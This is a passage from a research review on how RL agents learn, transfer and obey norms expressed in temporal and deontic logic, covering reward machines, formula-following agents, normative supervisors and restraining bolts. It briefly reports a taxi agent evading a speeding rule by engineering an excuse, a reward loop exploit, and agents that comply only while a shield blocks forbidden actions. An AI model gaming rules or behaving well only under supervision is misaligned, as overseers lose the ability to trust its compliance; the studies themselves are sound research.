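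*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. Its agent flies over a map and must visit certain kinds of region, such as clusters of buildings or trees. In the hardest task, it must visit buildings, trees, barrels and stones in that order and then return to buildings, and any deviation counts as failure. The method first learns an automaton for the task by asking a demonstrator to try sequences of stops and noting which succeed. It then learns a reward that depends on the automaton's memory, the agent's surroundings and its action.

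Memarian and colleagues trained this learner on a single map and tested it on ten new ones. They compared it with two reward learners, one with no memory and one with four bits of memory, each recording whether the agent had visited one kind of region. The table shows the share of runs on the new maps that completed the task.

| Memory available to the reward | Easiest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
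| Learned automaton | 95% | 96% |
| Four fixed bits | 93% | 11% |
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Without memory, the reward learner failed almost completely, much like the competing methods in Cho and colleagues' study. Four bits of memory raised its success rate on new maps to 93% on the easiest task, but were not enough for the hardest. Memarian and colleagues attribute this to the hardest task's repeated stop, because the bits cannot record a second visit.

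These figures suggest that much of the advantage in Cho and colleagues' study came from memory rather than logical notation. A learned reward can transfer well to a new layout once it has the right memory. But the best learner in the table is a hybrid, since its automaton is a learned rule. It also had more information than demonstrations provide, because it received feedback from the environment on whether each attempted sequence had completed the task. Memarian and colleagues did not compare this learner with a robot that used a rule alone.

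Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, also tested rewards with memory in new environments. A designer writes the reward as a short program that can use earlier events in the run, but leaves some numbers blank, such as the reward for unlocking a door. The learner fills in the blanks from up to ten demonstrations. Programs learned in an 8 × 8 maze helped agents learn faster in a 16 × 16 maze, and programs learned in a two-room maze helped them learn faster in mazes with up to nine rooms. In two of the three tasks, a single demonstration was enough.

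The designer supplied most of the norm in these programs. Zhou and Li gave two standard learners a reward based on a recurrent neural network, the kind of memory that Kasenberg and colleagues had suggested, and both earned almost nothing in the original key-and-door maze. These failures show that memory is not enough if the learner can't work out what to store in it.

Zhou and Li also describe a problem with reward functions that formulas avoid. If an agent gains more reward for picking up a key than it loses for dropping it, it can collect reward forever by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. The designer has to constrain the reward values to prevent this. Under a formula such as "eventually hold the key", the agent gains nothing by picking the key up again.

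Other studies learn the memory from behaviour alone but do not test the result in new environments. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) fits an automaton to the demonstrations, then learns a reward for each of its memory states. The program learned four tasks in a simulated office, including delivering coffee and patrolling four places in order. Two reward learners without memory learned only a simpler task, reaching one location.

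In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) learn a reward machine, an automaton that outputs a reward each time it reads a label. One of their tests used Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' grid with water, drying tiles and chargers. The robot collected as much reward as the expert, but their program used 1,000 recorded runs, while the formula learner had needed five. Their program also received the size of the machine and the possible rewards in advance.

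Topper and colleagues could have compared the two approaches directly, but they did not run the formula learner. It has to check which candidate formulas imply which others, and their machines would have produced trillions of pairs, which would have taken weeks or months to check. A formula learner can need far fewer demonstrations when its list of candidates is short, but it becomes impractical as the list grows.

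Another test involves a preference that a single yes-or-no formula cannot express. An office worker values strong coffee at 2 and weak coffee at 1. A formula could require strong coffee, but then it would treat weak coffee as no better than none. The robot learned to bring strong coffee every time and earned an average of 2.0, while the expert, who made occasional mistakes, earned 1.37.

For learned costs, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) presents a safety model that takes history into account. The model would be a suitable comparison for rules like those in Cho and colleagues' study, except that it learns from runs labelled safe or unsafe, and demonstrations of people obeying a norm contain no unsafe runs.

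Researchers are also reducing the information needed to learn rewards with memory. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) presents a method that works without observing the rewards or the machine's memory states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also remove the need for labelled propositions and show what trajectory data is sufficient to learn the machine. Their program can also request extensions to a trajectory where these would be informative. If such methods work beyond the gridworlds in which Shehab and colleagues tested theirs, a reward learner could identify the relevant events on its own, whereas most formula learners need someone to supply them.

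In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023), people write the formulas, and the program learns a reward from demonstrations ranked by how strongly they satisfy or violate those formulas. With five demonstrations per task, some of them failures, simulated robot arms learned to reach a target, place a cube and open a door, with success rates of at least 96% in testing.

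Puranic and colleagues report that the best competing reward learners needed between 16 and 100 demonstrations. They took these numbers from other papers, and they say one competing method could open the door after as few as four demonstrations, though its learning was less stable. The comparison also does not show that learned formulas transfer better than learned rewards, because people gave the program its formulas and the robots did the same tasks in training and testing. Puranic and colleagues leave generalisation to other tasks for future work.

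## Agents trained to follow formulas they have not seen

Cho and colleagues' robot arm could reuse a learned formula for a hole tilted at a new angle, but it needed four hours of training to act on it. Rules would transfer more easily if the robot could follow them immediately. Several groups have therefore trained agents that receive a formula as an input, along with their observations, and can follow new formulas without further training, an ability called zero-shot generalisation. The researchers usually write the formulas themselves, and none of the formulas are learned from watching people, so these studies show only whether an agent can act on a formula it is given.

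### Rewriting the formula as events occur

In *LTL2Action*, an early design by Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), the agent reads the formula as a syntax tree, with each operator above the parts it applies to. For F(red ∧ F green), "eventually" is at the top, "and" is below it, and the branches lead to "red" and to a second "eventually". A neural network turns the tree into a list of numbers, which the policy uses along with the agent's observations to choose an action.

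After every step, the program rewrites the formula to keep only what remains to be done. Once the agent has reached red, F(red ∧ F green) becomes F green. A formula p U q becomes true if q holds now, stays the same if only p holds, and becomes false if neither does. For the wet robot's duty, ¬charger U drying, an ordinary tile leaves the formula unchanged, a drying tile makes it true, and a charger makes it false. The agent earns 1 when its formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false.

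The rewritten formula serves the same purpose as the automaton's memory in a product model. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that an agent that sees only the current state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers its whole history.

This design has two weaknesses. The network must learn by trial and error what "until" and "eventually" mean. A standing prohibition such as G ¬lava can become false but never true, so an agent that obeys it forever never earns the reward.

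### When the nearest subgoal is the wrong one

Many other designs split a formula into subgoals and pursue them one at a time. This is easier to learn, but it can make an agent short-sighted. Suppose a robot must fetch a mug and then go to a coffee machine 5 metres to its right. One mug is 2 metres to its left and another is 4 metres to its right. A robot that plans only for the first subgoal goes to the nearer mug, on the left, and travels 2 + 7 = 9 metres in all. Going right would have taken 4 + 1 = 5 metres.

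Vaezipoor and colleagues built a small world with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent, so it cannot undo a wrong choice. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also contains a red square and the other a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. A short-sighted agent goes to a blue square without considering what comes next, and it succeeds half the time. Their own agent learned to choose the right room.

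### One subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that simplifies learning but makes the agent short-sighted. The program turns the formula into an automaton and uses the current memory state to determine what the agent must reach to make progress and what it must avoid so as not to break the formula. For example, a wet robot that needs to recharge must reach a drying tile while avoiding chargers. Once it is dry, it must reach a charger.

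The agent trains on random pairs of this kind and never sees a whole formula. It treats the "avoid" part as a hard constraint, with a penalty weight that depends on its situation. Where the sensors make this possible, the program also removes the symbols' names. For example, if the agent must reach blue and avoid green and yellow, it receives one set of distances to "reach" and another to "avoid", and no information about colour.

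Guo and colleagues tested the agent in two worlds. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid in which each of 12 letters appears twice. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers between coloured zones that it senses by lidar, which measures distances with light. The positions of the letters and zones are random in every run. For each world, they took four formulas from earlier work and wrote four longer ones with more prohibitions. One of the longer formulas means "stay out of magenta and yellow until you reach blue, then out of green until you reach yellow, then go to green, then stay out of blue until you reach magenta".

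The table compares their agent with DeepLTL, an earlier method that shows the agent the whole sequence of subgoals. The remaining runs neither satisfied nor violated the formula.

| World and formulas | Guo and colleagues (success, violation) | DeepLTL (success, violation) |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, shorter | 98%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| LetterWorld, longer | 95%, 0% | 76%, 1% |
| ZoneEnv, shorter | 99%, 1% | 91%, 4% |
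| ZoneEnv, longer | 98%, 1% | 87%, 3% |

LTL2Action did much worse. In LetterWorld its success rate fell from 62% on the shorter formulas to 24% on the longer ones, and its violation rate rose from 7% to 20%.

Some decline with length is unavoidable. An agent that completes each subgoal 95% of the time will complete a chain of 12 only 54% of the time. But DeepLTL also trains only on sequences up to a fixed length, so longer ones fall outside its training. Guo and colleagues' agent handles one pair at a time, so even a long formula gives it only pairs like those it trained on. In chains of up to 12 subgoals, its success rate stayed high while DeepLTL's fell quickly.

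Most norms are more like standing prohibitions than lists of places to visit. In one ZoneEnv test, the agent had to keep returning to the blue and green zones and never enter the yellow or magenta ones, in runs ten times as long as those in training. DeepLTL broke the prohibition in 39% of runs. Guo and colleagues' agent broke it in 7%, which would still be too often for a serious norm.

The agent also gives up on a subgoal that takes too long and tries another route through the automaton. This helps with a formula such as "avoid yellow until you reach either magenta or a place that is both blue and green" when blue and green never overlap on the map. The other methods tended to get stuck looking for the overlap.

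### Looking further ahead

The coloured zones in the original ZoneEnv stay where they are, so visiting one never rules out visiting another. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) modified the environment so that all the green zones disappear as soon as the agent enters a purple one. An agent that must visit both colours therefore has to visit green first, although the formula F purple ∧ F green doesn't specify an order.

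Jackermeier and colleagues' agent also works from an automaton, but it receives a sequence of steps leading to success. Each step consists of two short Boolean formulas, one for what moves the automaton forward and one for what to avoid. Suppose there are four propositions, a, b, c and d, and the automaton advances on any of the sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. DeepLTL would treat these as four separate items. Their program replaces them with a ∧ ¬c, so the agent can reuse what it has learned about a and about c. An attention mechanism then adjusts the agent's current step based on later ones, giving nearer steps more weight. If several sequences would satisfy the formula, the agent picks the one it estimates it is most likely to complete.

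The table shows success rates on four formulas that require the agent to visit green before purple.

| Formula in words | Guo and colleagues | DeepLTL | Jackermeier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit purple and green | 51% | 90% | 95% |
| Visit purple or red, then green | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| Avoid red until yellow, then visit green; also visit purple | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| Visit red, then yellow, then green without touching red after yellow; also visit purple | 13% | 47% | 81% |

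Guo and colleagues' agent does little better than chance on the first two, as expected given the locked rooms. The new agent does far better, but its success rate also falls on the longer formulas.

A second world, a simulated warehouse, has crates, vases and three marked regions. Several propositions can be true at once in this world, for example when the agent stands in region A with a crate and a vase. Across the two worlds, success rates ranged from 80% to 99% on 18 formulas that an agent can complete in finite time. Jackermeier and colleagues report that violation rates were also generally lower than for the other methods.

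They also trained the agent on sequences of at most two steps and tested it on sequences of up to 12. It did better than the other methods, though it too did worse on longer sequences. In another test, they trained it on combinations of at most two propositions and tested it on combinations of three. It reached a given region with both objects in 95% to 97% of runs. When it also had to put both objects down there, it succeeded in 96% of runs in region A, 89% in region B and 77% at the door, while DeepLTL succeeded in 4% to 12%.

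### Composing behaviours from demonstrations

The agents described so far learn by trial and error in a simulator. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, instead use demonstrations to teach a robot what it can do, rather than what it ought to do. Each demonstration is labelled with the propositions that were true at each moment. One network learns to propose short movements like those in the demonstrations. Another learns to predict which propositions will be true after the next change in the labels. Neither network is given any formulas during training.

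When a person supplies a formula, the program builds the formula's automaton and gives each memory state a value that is lower the further the state is from success. The robot proposes several movements and carries out the one with the highest expected value. Suppose the formula is "open the drawer, then turn on the light", the starting state has a value of 0.25, and the state with the drawer open has a value of 0.5. A movement with an 80% chance of leading to an open drawer has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. A movement that will probably turn on the light and has only a 10% chance of opening the drawer has an expected value of 0.275, so the robot chooses the first movement.

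In a simple navigation test, all 10,000 demonstrations showed an agent going to a single coloured region, but the trained agent completed sequences of one to five regions in every run. It also succeeded every time on three more complicated formulas, including one that required it to keep returning to all four regions, while the best competing method succeeded in 18%, 12% and 60% of runs. On a simulated workbench with a drawer, a sliding door, a button and a switch, a robot trained on six hours of unstructured human play carried out six composite instructions with an average success rate of 94.3%. A real robot arm trained on human demonstrations of pouring from a box into one or both of two bowls alternated between the bowls for three full cycles in all five trials.

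Adding a prohibition after training was harder. Zoellner and colleagues gave the simulated robot three extra constraints that were not in its vocabulary, such as keeping out of a certain region while turning off the switch. It completed the task and respected the constraint in only 14% of runs on average. Adjusting each movement to increase the constraint's satisfaction margin raised this to 92.7%. The adjustment works for distances and angles, where the margin shows whether the robot is getting closer to a violation. It would not work for a constraint like "the light is on", whose margin is the same whether the robot narrowly misses the switch or moves away from it.

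The robot also predicts only the next change in the labels, and Zoellner and colleagues say that they therefore cannot guarantee success on every formula.

### Reusing a formula's structure and learned values

*Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) uses formulas to speed up training on a new task, not to replace it. In the first example, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid must reach a green region, stay there for 4 time units and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 time units. In the second task, the regions are in different places and the robot must stay in the green one for 5 time units. The robot doesn't know the rule or the regions in either task. It receives only a reward of 100 or −10 at the end of each run.

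The program infers a formula for each task from the robot's successful and unsuccessful runs. For the second task, it looks for a formula that has the same operators as the first task's formula and differs only in its regions and times. If it finds one, it matches the memory states and clocks of the two automata. It can then copy the values the robot learned for each action, for instance from two cells left of the old green region to two cells left of the new one.

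| Training on the second task | Average number of runs to reach the best policy |
|---|---|
| Memory of the last five states, no formula | 834,590 |
| With the inferred formula | 13,850 |
| With the formula and copied values | 2,220 |

Most of the saving came from the formula, which specified what the robot had to remember. The counts for the last two rows must also exclude the 10,000 runs from which the program inferred the formula. With those runs included, copying the values reduces the total from 23,850 to 12,220, or by about half.

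In another example, the robot had to return regularly to a particular region, and the second grid was larger than the first. Copied values helped it earn high rewards sooner, but it needed about 6,000 runs to reach the best policy with or without them. Without the right formula, it had not reached that policy after two million runs.

### New combinations and new symbols

The studies of formula-following agents give good evidence that an agent can obey new combinations of symbols it already knows. This would be useful for learned norms, since adding a norm to a task by conjunction produces a new formula. The agents can also handle new arrangements of familiar letters and zones, because the arrangement changed in every training run.

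There is much less evidence about new symbols. Guo and colleagues increased the number of colours in ZoneEnv from four to ten without retraining, and the success rate stayed between 91% and 96%. But the robot sensed the new colours the same way as the old ones, and the program had already replaced colours with "reach" and "avoid". Guo and colleagues say that handling a proposition that needs a different kind of sensing, such as one about the robot's speed, is an open challenge. *PlatoLTL* (2026) also addresses generalisation across symbols.

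These agents are mostly untested in new physical surroundings as well. Larger zones lowered the success rate of every method that Guo and colleagues tried. They retrained the agent from scratch when they replaced the simple simulated robot, which only accelerates and steers, with a four-legged one. Most of these agents also must be given a labelling function. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) is an exception because its agent learns to recognise the symbols while it learns to follow formulas.

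None of these studies compares a formula-following agent with one that receives a learned reward, so they don't show that rules transfer better. The quality of the rule also depends on whoever supplies it, and Guo and colleagues warn that a badly written formula can lead to unsafe behaviour. For example, an agent that perfectly followed Cho and colleagues' learned ordering rule could still skip green and blue if it started in a red region.

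## Obligations, exceptions and what to do after a violation

A norm still applies to someone who has broken it, and often there is a further norm about what that person must do next. Suppose a robot must stay out of water and, if it gets wet anyway, must dry off before recharging. As a single temporal-logic formula, this is

G ¬water ∧ G(water → ((¬charger U drying) ∨ G ¬charger)).

The first splash makes the formula permanently false, even if the robot dries off afterwards. After that, a planner that only tries to satisfy the formula has no reason to look for a drying tile.

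### A privacy law that comes out wrong

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms. His example is an invented Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Anyone who collects it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

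A company with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for the offence of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing in the Act excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

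To translate the Act, he needs formulas for "forbidden" and "permitted". He writes "A is forbidden" as G ¬A. Deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A. Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. The Act then becomes four formulas:

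- ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B): without a court order, never collect personal information, or else destroy it.
- C → F A: with a court order, collecting it is permitted.
- G ¬A → G ¬D: if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information.
- F A → F D: if the first is permitted, so is the second.

Governatori adds an operator, ⊗, for compensation. The formula p ⊗ q is true if p always holds, or if p fails at some moment and q holds then or later.

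In the company's trace, C is never true, A and D happen at step 1, and B happens at step 2. The first formula holds because the destruction follows the collection, and the second holds because there is no court order. The third holds up to and including step 1 because its condition, G ¬A, is false, and after step 1 because the company collects no more medical information. The fourth holds because A and D happen together. The trace satisfies all four formulas at every step, so the company counts as compliant.

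The mistake arises because "A is forbidden" and "A never happens" have the same formula. Once the company collects personal information, the formula for that prohibition is false, so the ban on collecting medical information no longer applies.

The argument assumes that F is a fair translation of "permitted" and that each clause of the Act should have its own formula. Governatori concedes that he has refuted one translation and not LTL itself. He also agrees that F is an odd way to express permission, but thinks the alternative is to have no permissions at all. In fact, two ordinary formulas are enough to classify the company correctly:

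G((A ∧ ¬C) → F B) and G(D → C).

They also give the right verdict on the other situations he lists, although they don't show that a violation with compensation is worse than no violation.

Governatori anticipates this kind of reply and objects that people would have to work out what the law requires before they could write the formulas, so the logic would contribute little. The second formula shows why this matters for transfer. In the Act, the right to collect medical information depends on *permission* to collect personal information, while in the formula it depends on a court order. If parliament later allowed hospitals to collect personal information in emergencies, section 3 would automatically cover the new case, but somebody would have to rewrite G(D → C).

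### Repairing a violation and making an exception

Governatori notes that his paradox arises in standard deontic logic as well as in temporal logic. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every perfect world, meaning a world in which everyone does what they should. Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, explain the difficulty with a town of cat lovers that forbids dogs. The town also requires a fence at any house that has a dog and forbids fences at all other houses. In a perfect world there are no dogs and therefore no fences, so standard deontic logic cannot require a fence even from a household that has a dog.

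The duty to build the fence is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it arises only from a violation. A logic must distinguish degrees of imperfection to represent it. Calegari and colleagues do this with conditional preferences. Other things being equal, having a dog with a fence is better than having a dog without one, but having no dog is better still.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are easy to confuse with exceptions. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a well-known example about holiday cottages. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The white-fence rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so an inland owner who paints a fence white complies with that rule but still violates the ban on fences. The seaside rule is an exception, so a fence there is acceptable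 and can be any colour.

Suppose a learner sees many inland cottages without fences and a few with white ones. It could infer that white fences are a permitted exception, or that the owners of those few cottages broke a rule against fences. Both explanations fit what it saw, but a robot that accepted the first might put up white fences in the next village.

Permissions also come in two kinds. The cat lovers' town explicitly lets people keep cats, which deontic logicians call a strong permission. Keeping bobcats is permitted only because no rule mentions them, which is a weak permission. If the mayor later banned pets in general, the explicit permission could exempt cats from the ban, but bobcats would have no exemption.

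Defeasible deontic logic is designed for such exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The permission is a "defeater", which blocks the prohibition without requiring anybody to turn. In LTL, the exception has to go inside the rule:

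G((red ∧ ¬(right ∧ safe)) → ¬proceed).

Each further exception, such as one for ambulances, requires editing the formula again. In defeasible logic, each exception is a separate rule with its own priority.

### Why a scooter counts as a vehicle

The traffic example also depends on two constitutive norms, which state what counts as what, usually in a particular context, without requiring anything of anyone. One is that turning right counts as proceeding, and the other is that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

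Transfer depends heavily on constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. Suppose a delivery robot has learned three rules in a town with cars and motorbikes: vehicles must keep off the pavement, stop at red lights and use headlights after dark. It then moves to a town full of electric scooters. The rules stay the same, but they apply to scooters immediately if the town's constitutive norm classes scooters as vehicles, and not at all if it classes them as pedestrians.

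A labelling function could include the decision about whether a scooter counts as a vehicle, but this would be hard to learn from appearances. The same scooter can count as a vehicle in one town and not in the next, so pictures alone can't settle the question. Designers can also change an explicit norm without retraining the part of the robot that recognises scooters, although the robot still needs that part. A reward function with a penalty for "vehicle on pavement" would benefit from the same norm, so this advantage comes from shared concepts and not from deontic logic alone.

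### Teaching Pac-Man to be benevolent

In 2021 Neufeld, Governatori and two colleagues built a normative supervisor, a program that checks a learning agent's options before each move. It translates the current situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover determines which actions are forbidden. The agent then chooses the best of the remaining actions. If every action would break a norm, the supervisor allows those that violate the norms least overall.

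Neufeld tested the idea in Pac-Man. Eating a frightened ghost earns points, but the agent has a duty to be benevolent. Under two constitutive norms, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent.

In this study, Neufeld also used the theorem prover during training. The agent receives a penalty for each violation and tracks these penalties separately from its score. One version of the agent chooses the action with the highest expected score from those with the lowest expected penalties. Another uses a weighted sum of the two values.

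Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies violate the norms least, since doubling every penalty leaves the policies in the same order. But the weighted version still requires choosing a weight large enough for the penalties to outweigh the points.

The first test used a grid of 5 × 3 cells with one ghost. The two versions behaved identically.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
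|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor blocks moves | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor prevented violations but made the agent play badly, because it checked only the next move. Neufeld compares this to a car that must turn back at the entrance to a private road, although it could have taken another route from the start. Training with penalties taught the agent to plan ahead, and the supervisor caught most of the remaining violations.

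Neufeld then used a larger maze with a second, orange ghost. The duty of benevolence stayed the same, and one new constitutive norm extended it to the orange ghost, so that eating this ghost also counts as eating a person. After new training, the weighted agent ate 0.034 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for an agent without norms. The version that puts compliance first stayed at its starting point, where it could not eat any ghosts.

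A norm can also fail to transfer when an agent's features omit a distinction the norm depends on. Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts. An agent under the supervisor, which reads the norms directly, began eating them. The agent trained with penalties did not, because its features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colours. Once Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

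This system cannot handle some contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent must do a and, if it fails to, must do b. It could also do c. Because the agent can take only one action at a time, the obligation to do a forbids both b and c. Both receive the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer b to c.

Hatschka and colleagues ranked the norms instead. They replaced the theorem prover with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions. Each norm is a "weak constraint" that a solution may break for a penalty. The solver first minimises the penalty at the highest level of importance, then at the next level, and so on. For example, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. Standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from the two duties, and therefore concludes that everything is obligatory.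 With the child's needs at level 3 and the dinner at level 2, the solver's only answer is to help the child. The ranking also gives the expected results for the holiday cottages.

In the larger Pac-Man game, the new supervisor allowed 0.031 ghosts to be eaten per game, compared with 0.043 for the 2021 version, and took about a third less time. When only blue ghosts were protected, it reduced the number eaten from 0.01 to 0.001 per game, but the agent won 91% of games instead of 94%. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their agent would rather lose than eat a blue ghost. They also tried a rule that changes during the game. Pac-Man may not eat an orange ghost unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after each ghost it eats. This worked as they expected, but they had to use positions to specify which moves could lead to eating a ghost. They expect duties such as keeping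 a child dry to be harder to handle, because many actions can break them indirectly.

### Restraining bolts

Hatschka and colleagues' supervisor checks one move at a time, so it cannot plan several moves ahead to avoid a violation. A restraining bolt uses temporal logic to influence what an agent learns over a whole run. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) took the name from science fiction in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*. The agent learns its task from one set of features, and the authority restraining it writes rules about its own set in LTLf or a more expressive related logic. De Giacomo and colleagues show that, under general conditions, the agent can learn to conform to these rules as far as possible. Since the rules don't mention the agent's features, the authority could in principle attach the same bolt to another agent, which would have to learn how to comply.

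The original restraining bolt rewarded good behaviour. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) changed it to penalise violations, using a separate temporal formula to specify when each norm is violated. The case studies covered contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and temporal obligations.

The cat lovers' town shows why separate penalties help. Suppose keeping a dog carries a penalty of 5, and keeping one without a fence adds 3. A household with no dog and no fence gets no penalty, one with a dog and a fence gets 5, and one with a dog but no fence gets 8. This ranks the outcomes correctly and gives a household that already has a dog a reason to build a fence. It also avoids Governatori's paradox, because no formula has to mean "permitted". The formulas describe only the violations, and the severity of each is set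 separately by its penalty. But a person still has to write every exception into the violation conditions, so an amendment to the Privacy Act would require rewriting formulas.

The 2024 bolts also required people to find the penalties by trial and error and to retrain the agent whenever the norms changed. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents a version that uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective. An algorithm chooses the weights so that more important norms take priority. The new version can also accommodate changes to the norms, and it has formal guarantees about minimising violations.

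### Checking and repairing a trained policy

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) check an agent's obligations before deployment. In their logic, an agent ought to bring something about if every optimal policy guarantees it. Their program therefore computes the best policy for the agent's reward, deletes every action that policy would not choose, and uses a model checker to test whether the required formula holds in what remains. On a cart-and-pole balancing model with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, a check took 20 to 25 seconds.

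If the policy fails, a second program repairs it without changing the reward function. In the main test, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds, and each move has a 30% chance of going astray. The policy with the highest expected reward almost always takes the drone over a playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas required it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%. Whenever the policy falls short, the program adjusts the policy's action probabilities to make compliance more likely. Otherwise, it adjusts them to increase the expected reward. The repaired policy stayed close to the 75% threshold, and its expected reward fell from 142 to just under 120.

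Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. The drone ought to move to a checkpoint, and if it slips towards the playground instead, it ought to go back and try again. The program forced the slip and tested what the best policy would do from there. But the first duty existed only because they had put a high reward on the checkpoint. Obligations in this logic follow from the reward, so a badly chosen reward produces bad obligations.

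In another of their experiments, they trained agents in random gridworlds with a "shield" that blocked forbidden actions, and the agents learned only to increase their reward. When they removed the shield, the chance that an agent would comply was below 20% on average. An agent that behaves well under supervision may therefore not have learned the norm at all.

### What a machine learns and what people write

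*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, tries to cover the whole process from finding norms to obeying them. Models of several stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, supply arguments about whether a norm applies to the agent. The thesis calls these models "avatars". For example, one argument is that the norm against stopping on the road doesn't apply because the vehicle is a taxi, and a counterargument is that it does apply if there is a parking place nearby. A judge combines the arguments and reports any violation, and the agent learns to minimise violations first and maximise its reward second.

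Alcaraz tested the agent as a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid with three norms, about pavements, speeding and stopping. After training, it earned 77 out of a possible 79 points without a violation. In another version, where waiting to pick up a passenger was not penalised, the taxi waited until evening, when carrying a passenger counted as being late and so excused speeding. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent never broke a rule, but it put itself in a situation where the speeding rule did not apply. It could do this because a constitutive norm defined "late" by the time of day, whatever the reason for the delay.

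The taxi learned how to drive within the norms, but people had written the norms, the definitions and the arguments. ARIA, a separate algorithm in the thesis, takes a given norm, extracts exceptions to it from records of past decisions, and arranges them as arguments that a person can inspect. Alcaraz evaluated the two parts separately, testing ARIA's accuracy on standard classification datasets, so the thesis does not show a taxi obeying exceptions that a machine had found.

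The supervisors, restraining bolts and policy checks also start from norms that people have written. But Noothigattu and colleagues introduced the ban on eating ghosts in a 2019 study that used IRL to teach norms to an agent. The later systems replaced this learned behaviour with a written rule, which made the norm easier to inspect and change but left out the problem of learning it.

Some programs learn deontic rules from behaviour. Alcaraz reviews about 35 methods for finding norms, including several by Savarimuthu and colleagues that look for obligations and prohibitions in sequences of events. Scheutz and Little use IRL to infer which actions are obligatory, then generalise these obligations using labels on the states. Alcaraz objects that this cannot separate norms from convenience, since a person who takes the lift to the tenth floor is not obeying a rule against using the stairs. Cranefield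 and Dhiman's program can learn a permission that overrides an obligation. Tan and colleagues' robot adds exceptions to its rules when somebody allows an action the rules forbid. It also learns which objects count as owned, which is close to learning a constitutive norm.

Norms can also be learned by rule induction. *Normative Design Using Inductive Learning* (2011), by Corapi, De Vos and colleagues, represents a system of norms as an answer set program. A designer supplies sequences of events and the outcome the norms should produce, and the learner proposes new rules or changes to existing ones until the program gives those outcomes. ILASP, a later system by Law, Russo and Broda, can also learn weak constraints from examples of which solutions are better than others, so in principle it could learn rankings like those that Hatschka and colleagues wrote by hand. Both systems learn explicit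 rules, but from examples that somebody has chosen and labelled, which is easier than learning from people's everyday behaviour.

Contrary-to-duty obligations would be especially hard to learn by watching, because the evidence appears only after a violation. Cranefield and colleagues' language can express a norm against ever visiting node m together with a norm that requires visiting n after visiting m. But if one journey in 20 breaks the first norm, a newcomer who watches 20 journeys has a 36% chance of seeing no violation, and so no evidence about what should follow one. A designer who uses Corapi and colleagues' method doesn't have to wait for a violation, because one of the examples can show somebody breaking the rule.

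## Limits of expression and of learning with temporal formulas

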